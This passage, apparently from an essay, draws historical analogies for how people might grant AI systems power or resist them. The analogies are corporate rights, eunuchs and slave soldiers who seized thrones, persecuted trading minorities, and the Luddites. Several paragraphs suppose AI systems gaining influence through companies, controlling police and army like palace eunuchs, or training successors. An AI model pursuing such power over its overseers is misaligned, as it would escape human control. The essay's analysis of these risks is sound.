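Supporters of Montana's ballot initiative argue that a state can take back companies' powers because it creates the companies. Montana would revoke every power it had granted to companies and return only those needed for business (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025). Critics doubt that the Supreme Court will accept this, according to *Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

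Opponents of the Montana Plan challenged it in court on election night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result, according to the Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026). They included the state Republican Party, although an earlier poll for the campaign group Issue One had found that most Republican voters supported the measure. *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that by 20 November the initiative's sponsors were asking the court to let them defend it.

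This history suggests that people might let AI systems own property long before they approved of AI influence over politics, and that most opposition would come after the systems had gained rights that are hard to remove. State laws against AI personhood would block the most direct route to such rights, but AI systems could also gain influence through companies' existing rights. Ehrett cites a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide in which the chatbot company Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects speech whatever its source. Ehrett wrote for an institute that opposes AI personhood, so he has a reason to emphasise the danger, but the company did make that argument.

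Unlike AI rivals, companies are owned and run by people. Shareholders can replace the directors, and most profits eventually go to people. If an AI system ran a company for its own purposes, there might be no human directors to replace and no people receiving the profits. Like AI systems, though, companies are easy to multiply, since one person can register hundreds. The law gives companies no vote, which limits the influence copies could have in elections but not what they could buy.

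Usefulness seems to have mattered more than resemblance to humans in deciding what counts as a legal person. In the *Lavery* cases, lawyers asked New York courts to free two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy, arguing that they were legal persons. An appeals court refused because chimpanzees can't bear legal duties. A company can bear duties such as paying damages, and so could an AI system with a bank account.

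### Servants who could not found dynasties

Rulers have often feared their relatives and nobles more than strangers. Chinese emperors employed eunuchs, who couldn't father rival heirs. Sultans in Egypt bought boys from the steppe north of the Black Sea, trained them as cavalry and freed them. These soldiers, the Mamluks, had no local families, and their sons usually couldn't join the corps. The Ottoman sultans took Christian boys from the Balkans, converted them to Islam and made them Janissaries, elite infantry who at first couldn't marry while serving.

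Giving power to eunuchs often worked. Narses conquered Italy for the Byzantine emperor Justinian, and Zheng He led China's great fleets in the fifteenth century. Neither turned on his ruler, and both did their best-known work far from the capital, for emperors who were firmly in power.

Sharing power with servants failed for rulers when the servants controlled the troops near the throne. In ninth-century China, eunuchs commanded the palace army and often decided who became emperor. When Emperor Wenzong's allies tried to kill the leading eunuchs in 835, the eunuchs killed his ministers instead. Egypt's Mamluks, soldiers who had been bought as enslaved boys, murdered their new sultan in 1250, soon after his father died during a war, and Mamluks ruled the country until 1517. Most of them couldn't pass their position to their sons, but the corps continued because they kept buying new boys.

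Servants also found ways around the rules. China's Han dynasty allowed eunuchs to leave their titles to adopted sons. One eunuch's adoptive grandson, Cao Cao, became the dynasty's most powerful general, and his son ended the dynasty in 220. The Janissaries began to marry openly and enrol their own sons. They killed one sultan in 1622 and deposed another in 1807 after he tried to modernise the army. In 1826 Sultan Mahmud II shelled their barracks and abolished the corps, more than four centuries after his ancestors founded it.

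Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, compare many more rulers. They found that kings in Western Europe came to stay in power longer than Muslim rulers, and they attribute this partly to Muslim rulers' reliance on slave soldiers. European kings depended on landowning nobles, who could restrain a king without overthrowing him. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of slave soldiers, because the two regions differed in many other ways.

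This is perhaps the closest match to how elites might give AI systems influence. A president might prefer an AI chief of staff because it can't run against her, and a company's founder might trust an AI system more than an ambitious deputy. Such leaders could give AI systems a great deal of influence to keep it from human rivals, even if the public objected. The cases also suggest that the important question is whether the ruler keeps another force that could overrule the servants. An AI system that ran the police, the army and the communications between them would be in the same position as the palace eunuchs.

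Eunuchs seemed safe because they couldn't father heirs, but AI systems can be copied, and a system that trains its own successor has something like an adopted son. On the other hand, developers can test an AI system in a thousand invented situations and retrain it after each, which no sultan could do with a slave soldier. Slave soldiers also had ordinary human ambitions, which an AI system might not share.

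### Trading minorities

Some newcomers have become rich without gaining any armed force. In *World on Fire* (2003), Yale law professor Amy Chua studies "market-dominant minorities", ethnic minorities much wealthier than the majority around them. She argues that free markets enrich such a minority while elections give power to the poorer majority, and that politicians then win support by turning the majority against the minority. The result may be confiscation, violence against the minority, or an undemocratic government that protects it.

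Indonesia is one of her main examples. People of Chinese descent made up about 3% of the population and, by an estimate she cites, controlled about 70% of the private economy. Many of them prospered under President Suharto during three decades of growth, though his government suppressed Chinese culture. In May 1998, after a financial crisis had made millions of people poorer, rioters burned Chinese-owned shops and homes and attacked their occupants. More than a thousand people died, many of them looters trapped in burning shopping centres.

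Chua's critics doubt that democracy and markets are to blame. Idi Amin, who expelled most of Uganda's Asians in 1972, was a dictator and did not need to win elections. Estimates of Chinese Indonesians' wealth are also a poor guide to the wealth of the typical family, which was more likely to own a small shop than a conglomerate. Dirk Bezemer and Richard Jong-A-Pin tested her theory on 107 countries and found support for it in sub-Saharan Africa but no worldwide effect.

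The link between crisis and violence is better established. Robert Warren Anderson, Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama studied more than 900 European cities between 1100 and 1800, and found that people were more likely to persecute Jews after unusually cold growing seasons. The effect was strongest in weak states. Irena Grosfeld, Seyhun Orkun Sakalli and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that pogroms in the Russian Empire broke out when economic shocks coincided with political turmoil, mainly where Jews dominated moneylending and the grain trade. Lenders could let a debtor pay after the next harvest in calmer times, but during turmoil they demanded the money at once because they couldn't count on being repaid later.

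It also matters whether a minority offers something the majority can't provide. Saumitra Jha found that between 1850 and 1950, Indian towns that had been medieval trading ports, where Muslims had valuable overseas connections, were about five times less prone to Hindu–Muslim riots than other towns. In Germany, Sascha Becker and Luigi Pascali found that persecution of Jews became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones after the Reformation, when Protestants could compete with Jews as moneylenders.

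These findings concern how majorities behave, and they suggest that people's tolerance of AI systems during a boom is a poor guide to how they would act in a slump. An AI system that designs drugs nobody else could design should provoke less hostility than one that does the accounts more cheaply than people can. The most dangerous time would be a recession in which people blamed AI for unemployment and the government was too weak to keep order. People might then attack nearby targets, such as a data centre and its staff.

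Governments can also reduce the danger. After riots between Malays and Chinese in 1969, Malaysia aimed to raise the share of company ownership held by Malays and other indigenous people to 30%, and gave them preference in education and public jobs. Many Chinese Malaysians resented the policy, but their businesses survived, and a growing economy helped most groups get richer. A public share in AI companies might work similarly.

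AI systems differ from these minorities in two ways. A minority that makes up 3% of a country can't become the majority within a year, so fear of one was usually exaggerated, but AI systems might multiply that quickly. Expelling a minority is also an injustice to people with homes and families, whereas closing a data centre may not harm the AI systems running there. If so, people would have one less moral reason for restraint, which could make attacks on AI more common than attacks on people.

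### The Luddites

The Luddites objected to how employers used machines more than to the machines themselves. Nottinghamshire's stocking-makers had worked on knitting frames for generations. In 1811 they began smashing the frames of employers who cut pay, hired untrained workers or made cheap stockings from wide pieces of cloth, but they often spared those of other employers. Machines were a greater threat to Yorkshire's croppers, because shearing frames could do their skilled work of trimming the surface of woollen cloth.

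The stocking-makers also petitioned Parliament to regulate their trade. In 1812 the House of Commons passed a bill, but the House of Lords rejected it. That year Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties. After trials at York in January 1813, the authorities hanged 17 men.

Factory owners and buyers of cheap cloth gained first. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, thinks wages began to recover sooner. On Allen's figures, a cropper who was 30 in 1812 would have been nearly 60 before workers in general made large gains, and his trade had disappeared by then.

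The Luddites lost because the government sided with the owners. It was at war with France and feared revolution, and few of the Luddites could vote. Where the authorities sympathised with workers, machines spread more slowly. Several German cities banned the ribbon loom in the seventeenth century, and the Holy Roman emperor also banned it in 1685. The Swing rioters' violence helped other people win the vote and delayed the return of threshing machines to parts of southern England.

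For AI, this suggests that resistance depends less on how angry workers are than on whether they have allies in government. Today's translators and accountants can vote, which makes them stronger than the croppers, and they can ask for terms as the stocking-makers did. But they may wait longer for gains, because textile factories needed many workers, who could eventually demand better pay, while AI companies might not need many.

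### Cases picked for their endings

These cases provide little evidence about rulers who refused to share power and kept it. The Mamluks and the Luddites are famous because of what happened to them. So are the companies that won legal rights, while many failed claims to personhood are forgotten. Chua started from outbreaks of violence, Acemoglu and Robinson's four main countries all became democracies, and Treisman counted only rulers who lost.

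An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 rulers relied on slave soldiers, and the soldiers overthrew ten of them. Historians write about all ten coups but only ten of the 90 uneventful reigns. Someone who read every book would think slave soldiers overthrew half their masters, when they overthrew one in ten.

Hand-picked cases can still show that something can happen and how. The Mamluk case proves that a ban on heirs doesn't always prevent a takeover, even if takeovers were rare. To estimate how often something happens, researchers need data that include the places and years where it didn't happen. The studies of European voting reform, persecution in European cities and riots in Indian towns meet that standard, so they deserve more weight than the stories of Cao Cao or the croppers.

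### Differences from every earlier newcomer

AI systems can multiply and improve much faster than any earlier group. Britain took 96 years to get from the first Reform Act to equal voting rights for men and women, and the Janissaries took about two centuries to become a danger to their sultans. In both cases, people had time to notice mistakes and sometimes to correct them. If AI systems went from useful to dominant within a few years, a concession that seemed safe when people made it could be irreversible by the next election.

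People also design AI systems and can try to choose what those systems want, which no elite ever did with the poor. The Ottomans came closest by raising Janissaries from boyhood, and that worked for generations. If developers succeed in building systems that don't want power, nothing will force people to concede any, and the threat theory predicts that they won't. People could still hand such systems power because it is convenient. If developers only think they have succeeded, people may trust AI systems with more power than they would have given a human rival.

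AI systems may have no interests of their own. Rulers could offer the poor food and votes, and trading minorities safety, in return for peace. Concessions and threats wouldn't work on a system that wants nothing, but it would also have no reason to rebel. Any conflict would then be with its owners, and the history of companies would be a better guide than the history of the Mamluks, the slave soldiers who seized power in Egypt.
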